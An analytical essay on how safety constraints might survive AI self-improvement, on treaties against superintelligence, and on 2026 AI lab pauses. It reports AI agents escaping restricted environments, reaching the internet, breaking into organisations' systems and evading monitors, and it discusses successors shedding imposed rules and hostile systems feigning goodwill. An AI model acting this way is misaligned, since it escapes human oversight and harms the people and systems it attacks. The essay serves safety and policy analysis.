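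Paul Christiano and colleagues found a solution in 2013. If the agent knows its own probabilities only to within some margin, however small, it can assign 50% without contradiction, because it can't tell whether the exact figure is slightly below 50%. But no practical computer could run their system.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer could, in principle, run. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. Borrowing from markets, it treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices must be good enough that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and can lose only a limited amount could make unlimited profits.

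Suppose the algorithm kept pricing tickets for "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for one distant digit after another. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sold these tickets would earn an average of 20 cents on each, and the total profit would grow without limit. The algorithm therefore has to learn to price them at about 10 cents, long before it can calculate the digits.

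An algorithm of this kind, called a logical inductor, also trusts its own future beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines this property exactly. Roughly, on the condition that its probability for a statement will be above 70% after more computation, the inductor's current probability should be at least about 70%. As in Christiano's system, the future probability is available only to limited precision, which avoids the paradox. The inductor also satisfies the Vingean principle, because it defers to conclusions it can't yet reach.

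This improves on the descending chain because trust doesn't run out after a fixed number of steps. But this trust extends only to the beliefs of later stages of the same algorithm, so it doesn't cover a successor with a different design or different goals. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

### Theorems about agents that keep their properties

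Demski has continued this line of research with agents that maximise expected utility. He says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them in later versions of itself, so they repeat like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves several tiling theorems.

In their most interesting theorem, the agent doesn't know what its later self will do, only that it will follow the same rule of taking the action with the highest expected utility. A self-modification would force the later self to take a particular action. If the agent expects the later self's free choice to be at least as good as anything it could force now, it gains nothing by modifying itself.

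The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't force further self-modifications. The way the agent thinks must affect outcomes only through its actions. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

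Some of these limits may never go away. An agent can learn from experience whether a temporary change was a good idea, but it can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change, because they go on forever.

A second paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust* (2025), no longer treats self-modifications as a special class of actions with guaranteed effects, according to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update*. In the new model, any action has some probability of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, because an AI could damage its own hardware by accident or install a program that interferes with its computation.

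Abram Demski's current project uses two logical inductors, one to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI, according to the research training programme MATS (*Abram Demski*). He asks when one should trust the other. This is closer to what people need to know, since a machine could have excellent reasons to trust its later versions without giving people any.

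Even a perfect tiling theorem would protect bad properties, such as a harmful goal, as well as good ones. Whether a constraint survives also depends on whether it is part of the system's goals. An agent often has a reason to preserve its own goals, but that reason doesn't extend to a rule it follows only because people enforce it. If a network restriction slows its work, for example, the agent has a reason to leave the restriction out of its successor.

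### Systems that don't reason by proof

Several of Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. One expected AI systems to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it is useful but don't decide what to do by proving theorems. Another thought a system could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use. People trust their reasoning most of the time without being able to prove that it is sound.

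Soares agreed with most of this, and Fallenstein and Soares had already said that real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. He replied that heuristics approximate some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails, the approximation probably won't work well either. But this doesn't show that heuristics fail where proofs do. A logical inductor is also an idealised reasoner, and it has a form of self-trust that a theorem prover can't have.

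The reviewers were right about the systems themselves. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Today's self-improving coding agents edit their own code and keep the versions that do well on programming benchmarks. They don't have to prove that a change is worthwhile, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them.

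Benchmarks are a poor substitute, though. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, so they judge an agent by its descendants. If an agent's score can be misleading about how capable its descendants will be, passing a safety test is also weak evidence of how those descendants will behave.

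Benchmarks are also subject to Goodhart's law. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a system that uses a proxy to guide its self-improvement can do worse on its true objective, even if it never modifies its goals. For example, a system that keeps whichever version triggers the fewest safety alarms may end up with versions better at avoiding alarms.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up on exact verification and aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That seems to be the most anyone can expect from systems trained on data. The Vingean principle still applies to them because it follows from the successor being smarter, not from the use of proofs. The parent system, or a person, has to judge the successor from incomplete evidence and will sometimes be wrong.

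### How small risks add up

If a constraint survives each generation with probability p, and failures are independent, it survives n generations with probability pⁿ, just as for a world model that may fail at any step. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37. The table gives other cases. If software quality doubled with each generation, nine generations would be enough for the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate.

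| Chance of surviving one generation | 9 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p and failures probably aren't independent. They may, for example, have a common cause. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the constraint is designed well enough to always survive, and a 1% chance that a flaw makes it fail at once. Its probability of surviving the first generation is still 0.99, but so is its probability of surviving a hundred generations.

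The risk could also grow as the systems become more capable and less like the ones people tested. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by a twentieth of its value with each generation, it reaches about 12% by the hundredth. The chance that the constraint survives all hundred generations is then about 7%, compared with 37% at a constant risk of 1%, even though the starting risk is ten times lower.

Selecting the best-scoring versions of a system can also raise the risk. If a constraint makes the system slower or less useful, versions that have lost it will tend to score better. People can lower the risk by inspecting each generation. If they catch and repair nine out of ten failures, an average risk of losing the constraint of 1% per generation falls to 0.1%, and its chance of surviving a hundred generations rises from 37% to 90%. But inspection gets harder as the systems become more capable than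 the inspectors.

Measuring p would take more evidence than anyone is likely to have. To be 95% confident that p, the risk per generation, is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 comparable trials without a failure. They could run many trials on present models, but these would be comparable only if later generations fail at the same rate.

### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Experiments with current models show that a trait can pass from one model to another without anyone intending it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the sequences, which didn't mention the animal. In their best-known example of what they call subliminal learning, the animal was the owl, and the student named it as its favourite about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before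 training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It reports that the effect also appeared in small open models, both in its own experiments and in other researchers' work. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small number of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. If this is right, students trained in other ways may not pick up such traits. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for its models.

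The student may also acquire traits slightly different from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on a teacher's numbers often makes related traits more likely too, and that traits fall into clusters. So even if something passes to a successor, it may not be recognisable as the original constraint.

Subliminal learning could help a constraint survive, but it could also preserve a defect that developers thought they had filtered out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues didn't observe subliminal learning when the teacher and student came from different base models, so a successor built from scratch might inherit neither the constraint nor the defect. Their experiments don't provide an estimate of p. They cover a single step between models of similar ability, and a preference for an animal is much simpler than a rule about what a system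 may do.

A constraint kept outside the system doesn't depend on each generation passing it on to the next. For example, a company could require human approval before each new generation starts training. This rule would work only if the company could enforce it against increasingly capable systems and didn't drop it to keep up with a competitor that had no such rule.

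## Treaties to prevent war with, or the building of, a superintelligence

Governments could relieve the pressure on companies to drop their safety rules by binding all competitors at once. The Universal Global Peace Treaty would let states build a superintelligence but commit them not to use it for war. Other draft treaties would ban anyone from building one.

### Wars fought with a superintelligence and wars fought by one

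Draper's *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of war. In "ASI-enabled" war, a state uses a superintelligence as a weapon to dominate the world. In "ASI-directed" war, the superintelligence fights for itself. Governments decide whether to start the first kind, and they can sign treaties and suffer sanctions. It is much less clear how a treaty could prevent the second kind.

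Draper thinks ASI-enabled war could turn into ASI-directed war. He expects politicians to override the values the designers gave the system and aim it at their rivals. A system built to defeat rivals by force and deception might then turn on its own government, perhaps when that government tried to restrain it. Draper wrote that a superintelligence emerging while war is still normal "may constitute" a catastrophic risk. Carayannis and Draper (2022) dropped the "may" in the journal version of *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*.

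War could also break out before anyone finishes a superintelligence. In *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, Carayannis and Draper (2023) expect a Chinese system to follow very different principles from an American or Russian one, which might lead a rival to attack first. The race could be close. Draper cites Bostrom's study of six twentieth-century technology races, in which the leader was between one and sixty months ahead. If automated research ran ten times as fast as today's, a one-month lead would equal ten months of progress at today's pace, so the trailing state would have more reason to attack early.

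### What the peace treaty would commit states to

The main text of Draper's treaty commits its members to lasting peace, measured by a falling number of deaths in armed conflict. He describes this part as largely symbolic. The more specific commitments are in five optional protocols, and a state has to accept at least one of them to join:

1. Not to declare or wage nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including war enhanced by a superintelligence.
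2. Not to declare or wage conventional war against another state.
3. Not to declare that a state of war exists with another state.
4. To end existing international conflicts through negotiated peace treaties.
5. To end existing civil wars in the same way.

The treaty would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it. States that broke either of the first two protocols would face sanctions and then armed action through the UN. Those that broke any of the other three would face sanctions but not armed action.

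Draper made the treaty this flexible to attract as many states as possible. But a state could join by accepting only the fifth protocol, without promising anything about superintelligence. Draper also acknowledges that enforcement would stay as it is now. The UN Charter already requires members to refrain from using force against each other, but any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. The United States and China, which seem the most likely to build a superintelligence, are both permanent members.

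### Conforming instrumentalism

Draper relies on social pressure to make up for weak enforcement. He takes his theory from the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who studied American and British archives to find out why the two governments joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. Mantilla found plenty of self-interest in the records, but also constant concern about how other countries would see the decision, a combination he called "conforming instrumentalism". A purely "realist" theory, by contrast, holds that states sign such treaties to win praise and break them whenever compliance becomes too burdensome.

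For example, American officials gave weight to "the court of public opinion" when they decided that other states' violations would not necessarily release the United States from its obligations. British officials thought a "civilized state" should take the lead, and Britain ratified the conventions despite doubts that they were workable and that others would reciprocate. The Americans also hoped to deny the Soviet Union a propaganda victory by ratifying first, but the Soviet Union ratified before they did.

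This is good evidence that concern for its reputation can lead a powerful state to join a treaty, but weaker evidence that it would make the state comply. Draper notes that governments make these two decisions at different times and perhaps for different reasons. The Geneva Conventions also require much less, since they restrict how states fight but don't forbid fighting. A government that expected a superintelligence to give it permanent control of the world would have little reason to worry about its reputation afterwards.

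### Whether a superintelligence would respect the treaty

Draper's most unusual claim is that the treaty could influence the superintelligence as well as the states. It would signal that peace is a major part of what humanity wants, and the system might then limit a war or refuse to fight it. This argument needs three premises:

1. The system would take the treaty as evidence that humanity wants peace.
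2. It would care about what humanity wants, or about its own standing among the treaty's members.
3. It would care enough to give up a war that it would otherwise fight.

The first premise is plausible, although the system would see other evidence too. Draper himself cites a list of 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people.

The second premise is the main problem. Draper accepts the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligence need not care about people. States care about their reputation partly because they need allies and trading partners, and a system able to defeat all of them together might need neither. Draper concedes that there is "probably little hope for humanity" if a superintelligence takes a purely realist view of international politics.

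The claim is most convincing if designers have succeeded in giving a system the goal of doing what humanity wants, but its government then orders it to attack. The treaty would be evidence that the order conflicts with humanity's wishes, especially if that government had signed it. But the treaty helps only after the designers have solved the much harder problem of giving the system the right goal. Such a system would also have many other reasons to think people don't want a world war.

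Another of Draper's arguments doesn't require the system to care about people. The treaty might make humans more predictable and make them seem less threatening, so the system would have less reason to strike first. It might also make states more likely to unite against an aggressor. Suppose a system values winning a war at 1, losing it at 0 and staying at peace at 0.6. It will attack if its chance of winning is above 60%. If the treaty lowers that chance from 70% to 50%, the system keeps the peace. But a system capable enough to win 99% of the time even with the treaty would still attack. At best, this mechanism would restrain what Draper calls a "young" superintelligence.

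He also suggests studying whether to let a young superintelligence sign the treaty to show goodwill. A signature would be evidence of goodwill only if peaceful systems were more likely to sign than hostile ones. A hostile system that wasn't yet strong enough to win would have a good reason to sign, because it would gain time and trust, so a refusal would be more informative than a signature. If both kinds of system were certain to sign, people who thought there was a 30% chance that this one was hostile should still think so after it signed.

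### The fusion breakthrough

Draper planned to use a breakthrough in nuclear fusion to launch the treaty. The breakthrough would be a "burning plasma", in which the reaction supplies most of its own heat, and he expected it between about 2025 and 2035. His precedent was the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed US proposal to ban atomic weapons and put nuclear energy under UN control, and he saw fusion as a second chance.

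It came earlier than he expected. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a small capsule of fuel, produced burning plasmas in 2020 and 2021. In December 2022 it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But these reactions last less than a billionth of a second, and no one has yet produced a sustained one. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, isn't scheduled to use the necessary fuel until 2039, after Draper's window ends.

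No government seems to have used any of these results to start peace negotiations. In December 2023 the United States announced a plan to cooperate on fusion with about 35 countries, but the plan covered research, supply chains and regulation.

This isn't very surprising. The Baruch Plan was about a new weapon that every country had reason to fear, and it still failed. Fusion power doesn't create a comparable fear, and states have had fusion bombs since the 1950s. The treaty doesn't depend on fusion, though, so its supporters could choose another occasion. A serious AI accident would at least draw attention to the danger the treaty is meant to address.

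### Capping the compute

Other treaties would prevent a superintelligence from being built, so they don't depend on what it would want. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems whose training takes more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same main limit and specifies its enforcement in much more detail.

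| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³ |
| Allowed under supervision | Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, if developers show they have safeguards | Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, if the developer reports them in advance and an international agency doesn't object |
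| Hardware | States report large concentrations of advanced chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Inspections | States negotiate a procedure later | Continuous at declared facilities, and within 24 hours at suspected secret ones |
| Response to violations | Reports to the UN Security Council | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack |

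Like the cautious checker that rejects every program with an open-ended loop, a compute cap prohibits much that is harmless, but inspectors can measure computation without defining harm or understanding a system's goals. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the limit. Miotti's draft bans possessing and using such systems as well as developing them, so states would have to withdraw GPT-4 and nearly every leading model since. The If Anyone Builds It draft would allow existing models to keep running on monitored chips.

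### Finding hidden chips

An H100 chip can perform up to 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so clusters below the size limit pose little risk at present. Reaching that total in a month would take about 390 chips at full speed, or about 1,000 at a more realistic 40%. Those 1,000 chips would use about 0.7 megawatts, less than a thousandth of what the largest data centres use, and would probably not show up in satellite images.

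The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would track AI chips from the factory onwards. States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their registers of large clusters every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. The largest gap is probably existing chips, which states would have 120 days to find and register.

One hidden run slightly above the limit wouldn't produce a superintelligence with today's methods. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over a year would take about 80,000 H100s and 56 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide. The drafters set the limit low enough to leave a margin for some cheating.

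Inspectors have to make sure that nobody is secretly training a model at declared facilities. They could install cameras, measure power use and data traffic, or rerun some of the declared work elsewhere to check that the results match. These methods may not be reliable enough. Under the draft, the operator has to switch the chips off if inspectors can't get sufficient assurance. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, but it would also give states with important data centres a strong reason not to join.

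Miotti leaves most of this to later negotiations. His treaty would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, perhaps long before its members had agreed on how to inspect each other.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then in six years 16 chips could do in a day what takes them two years today. To have the same effect, the limit would have to fall by two thirds every year, from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ in a little over six years.

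Because of this problem, Miotti's draft requires members to review the limit at least once a year. But as the limit falls, it affects more people. With a limit of 10²¹ FLOP, one H100 could exceed it in less than two weeks, so inspectors would have to watch individual chips.

The If Anyone Builds It draft is also meant to slow progress in algorithms. It restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train one model across many scattered computers. An international agency would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. It could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The annotations cite a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model.

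If so few people matter, monitoring them seems feasible. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and the draft lets existing models keep running. Measurements of power and data traffic might show that a chip is running a model rather than training one, but would hardly show whether the model is helping a chemist or looking for a better training algorithm. To find that out, inspectors would have to read what the model writes, which governments and companies would probably resist.

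### The power to enforce a ban

An agency that can inspect data centres and ban research could abuse its power. The If Anyone Builds It draft puts its agency under a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each state has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority. In an emergency, the agency's director can immediately change the compute limits or which research is restricted, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

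Military force is a greater worry. The draft allows a member to attack AI facilities, even in a country that never joined the treaty, if there is "credible evidence" of an attempt to build a superintelligence. Unauthorised training above the limit automatically counts as such an attempt. Force must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, attackers must minimise harm to civilians, and nobody may use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory. Members can also complain about misuse. But the state that feels threatened seems to be the first judge of the evidence, so these rules would help more after an unjustified attack than before one. If that state is mistaken about a data centre, it could start the kind of war that Draper's treaty is meant to prevent.

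The drafters accept this danger because they consider the alternative worse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired them. The drafters consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so a treaty that didn't stop four countries from building one would have failed.

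*Global, selective, or both* similarly argues that only global agreements on AI weapons are useful, because if even one country develops such weapons, others have an incentive to follow. A ban on superintelligence has one advantage, because a country outside the treaty would still need advanced chips, and the If Anyone Builds It draft prohibits members from selling it any. That could stop most countries, but a treaty without the United States or China would be much harder to enforce.

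### Where the US–China talks stand

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't announced any limits on developing it. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

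Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

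This would be a small step towards preventing ASI-enabled war, but it is unclear how firm the agreement is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new agreement.

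The incident channel resembles the hotline in Miotti's draft. The two governments have announced nothing like the draft's compute cap, and at the Shenzhen summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

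The United States and China are each gathering partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, and 37 members of a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. The United States has also tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Enforcing a compute cap would also require knowing where chips are and who uses them. But Washington uses its controls to stay ahead of China, which is responding by developing its own chips. An international agency would find a separate Chinese supply chain harder to track without Beijing's cooperation.

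## Pauses and pacing rules in 2026

An AI company can stop a training run within a day, without any agreement between the US and China. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, and by the end of November their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were asking for rules to slow the whole industry. Most of these rules specify what must happen when AI reaches a certain threshold, rather than on a certain date, so they could work even if every forecast of an intelligence explosion turned out to be wrong.

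### Replacing the forecast with a threshold

US stock exchanges have a rule of this kind. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, they normally halt trading for 15 minutes. Nobody has to predict the crash. The rule works because everyone accepts the index as the measure, computers detect the fall at once, and the exchanges control whether anybody trades.

A similar rule for AI needs a threshold that people can measure, notice in time and enforce. Measurement is already a problem: if a rule applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours, nobody could say whether it covered the early Claude Mythos Preview, because METR's interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The rule could require companies to act unless they can show a model is below the threshold, but it would then stop some models that are safely below it.

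Whether people notice in time depends on how long they take to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability D, capability doubles every d days, and noticing and responding takes R days. The threshold then has to be no higher than

D · 2^(−R/d)

If capability doubles every four months and a legislature needs a year to respond, the threshold that triggers a response has to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the threshold has to be about a billionth of that level, which is too low to be useful. Even at that faster pace, a company that can respond in two weeks could set its threshold at a little under half. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Governments that slow have to write the rule long before anyone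 reaches the threshold.

Enforcement is the hardest part. A company that sets its own threshold can ignore or rewrite it, and has the most reason to do so when a competitor is close behind.

### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues also expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. For example, governments could require a company to meet certain conditions before it continues to develop or deploy automated researchers. The company might have to monitor its research systems closely, consult outsiders, or keep capability growth within a limit for a given period.

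Suppose such a limit allowed software quality to double at most once every four months. It would have no effect at the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario, it would apply from the second doubling onwards, and the same nine doublings would take about three years. Unlike a cap on compute, the limit would also cover better algorithms, and setting it would not require knowing r. But compliance would be harder to check, because software quality has no agreed unit, whereas inspectors can count chips.

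Companies are unlikely to accept a limit unless they can check that their competitors are following it. Chan and colleagues therefore want verification tools ready before an agreement is reached. They also suggest that governments, companies and data-centre operators work out how to pause particular workloads. An operator could then stop a group of AI agents that was designing its successor while leaving the data centre's other programs running.

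Outsiders can't do any of this without knowing what happens inside the companies, which use new models for their own research before anyone else sees them. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't cover this internal use adequately or don't specify what to report. Governments could require independent auditors to evaluate a model before its developer uses it internally, or could place auditors inside the company. US regulators already supervise nuclear power stations and banks in similar ways. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed some threshold for that ability.

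Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse these powers. With a badly designed mechanism, a government could slow research at every company except the one it favoured. The option to pause particular workloads seems especially open to this abuse, because officials could use it to choose which companies' work to stop.

### What the companies stopped

Anthropic has had its own conditional rule for years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakens the rule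 in close races, when companies are most tempted to skip safeguards.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters on work that let them execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports another trigger, preliminary evidence that the upcoming GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's safety thresholds.

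The pause was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI says it started that run on 28 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on the same day as the pause announcement. OpenAI had good reasons to revise the document, which was written before AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. But a threshold constrains a company much less if the company can revise it just as a model reaches it. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and two days later it began releasing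 the model, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. A month later it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and most other use of its most capable models with tools. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as admitting that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the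 live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

Eleven days were enough to find and repair serious weaknesses, which is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful. It's less clear that they were enough to make training safe. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. But in an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. A conditional rule needs a condition for restarting as well as for stopping, and here OpenAI alone decided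 when the condition for restarting was met.

During the second pause, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a conditional rule working as intended, since a test result stopped the release before customers had the model. But withholding a model from customers does little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because the model can still do research inside the company. Elon Musk made a similar distinction in September, according to Outlook India, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities.

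These events show that companies can stop specific work quickly after an incident or a bad test result, even when stopping sets them back considerably. They are much weaker evidence that companies can sustain a long pause or coordinate a joint one. Each company acted alone, and none of the training pauses lasted more than several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also both acted after their models had attacked real systems, and stopping after a more dangerous incident might be too late.

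### From pausing to pacing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. "Pacing the frontier" means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. The phrase is also the name of an open letter he links to. He argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

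Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

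He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI promised to match it. The wider agreement would need government help, partly because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult.

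That help did not come. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. These terms could make a company's safety work more visible to outsiders, but they don't limit how fast the company may develop AI.

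One part of the plan has since begun. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. They are the closest so far to the auditors Chan and colleagues recommend, but Anthropic grants the access voluntarily and no law requires it to continue.

### Anthropic's delay

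On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would extend the delay if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by then. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. Amodei said that no incident, or suspicion of one, had led to the delay.

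This is better evidence of foresight than anything OpenAI did in August or September. But it came four months after Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins, so it doesn't show that a company would slow down before the first serious sign. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic has used the time to isolate the computers that train its most sensitive models and fix more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than a hundred other employees are to follow.

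Amodei doesn't expect other companies to copy all this voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and proof of safety at fixed thresholds. Public agencies or licensed companies would run the tests, and a bad result could block a model's training or release. According to Punto Informatico, such a law has a better chance in the new Congress, where the Democrats have a majority, but Trump could veto it.

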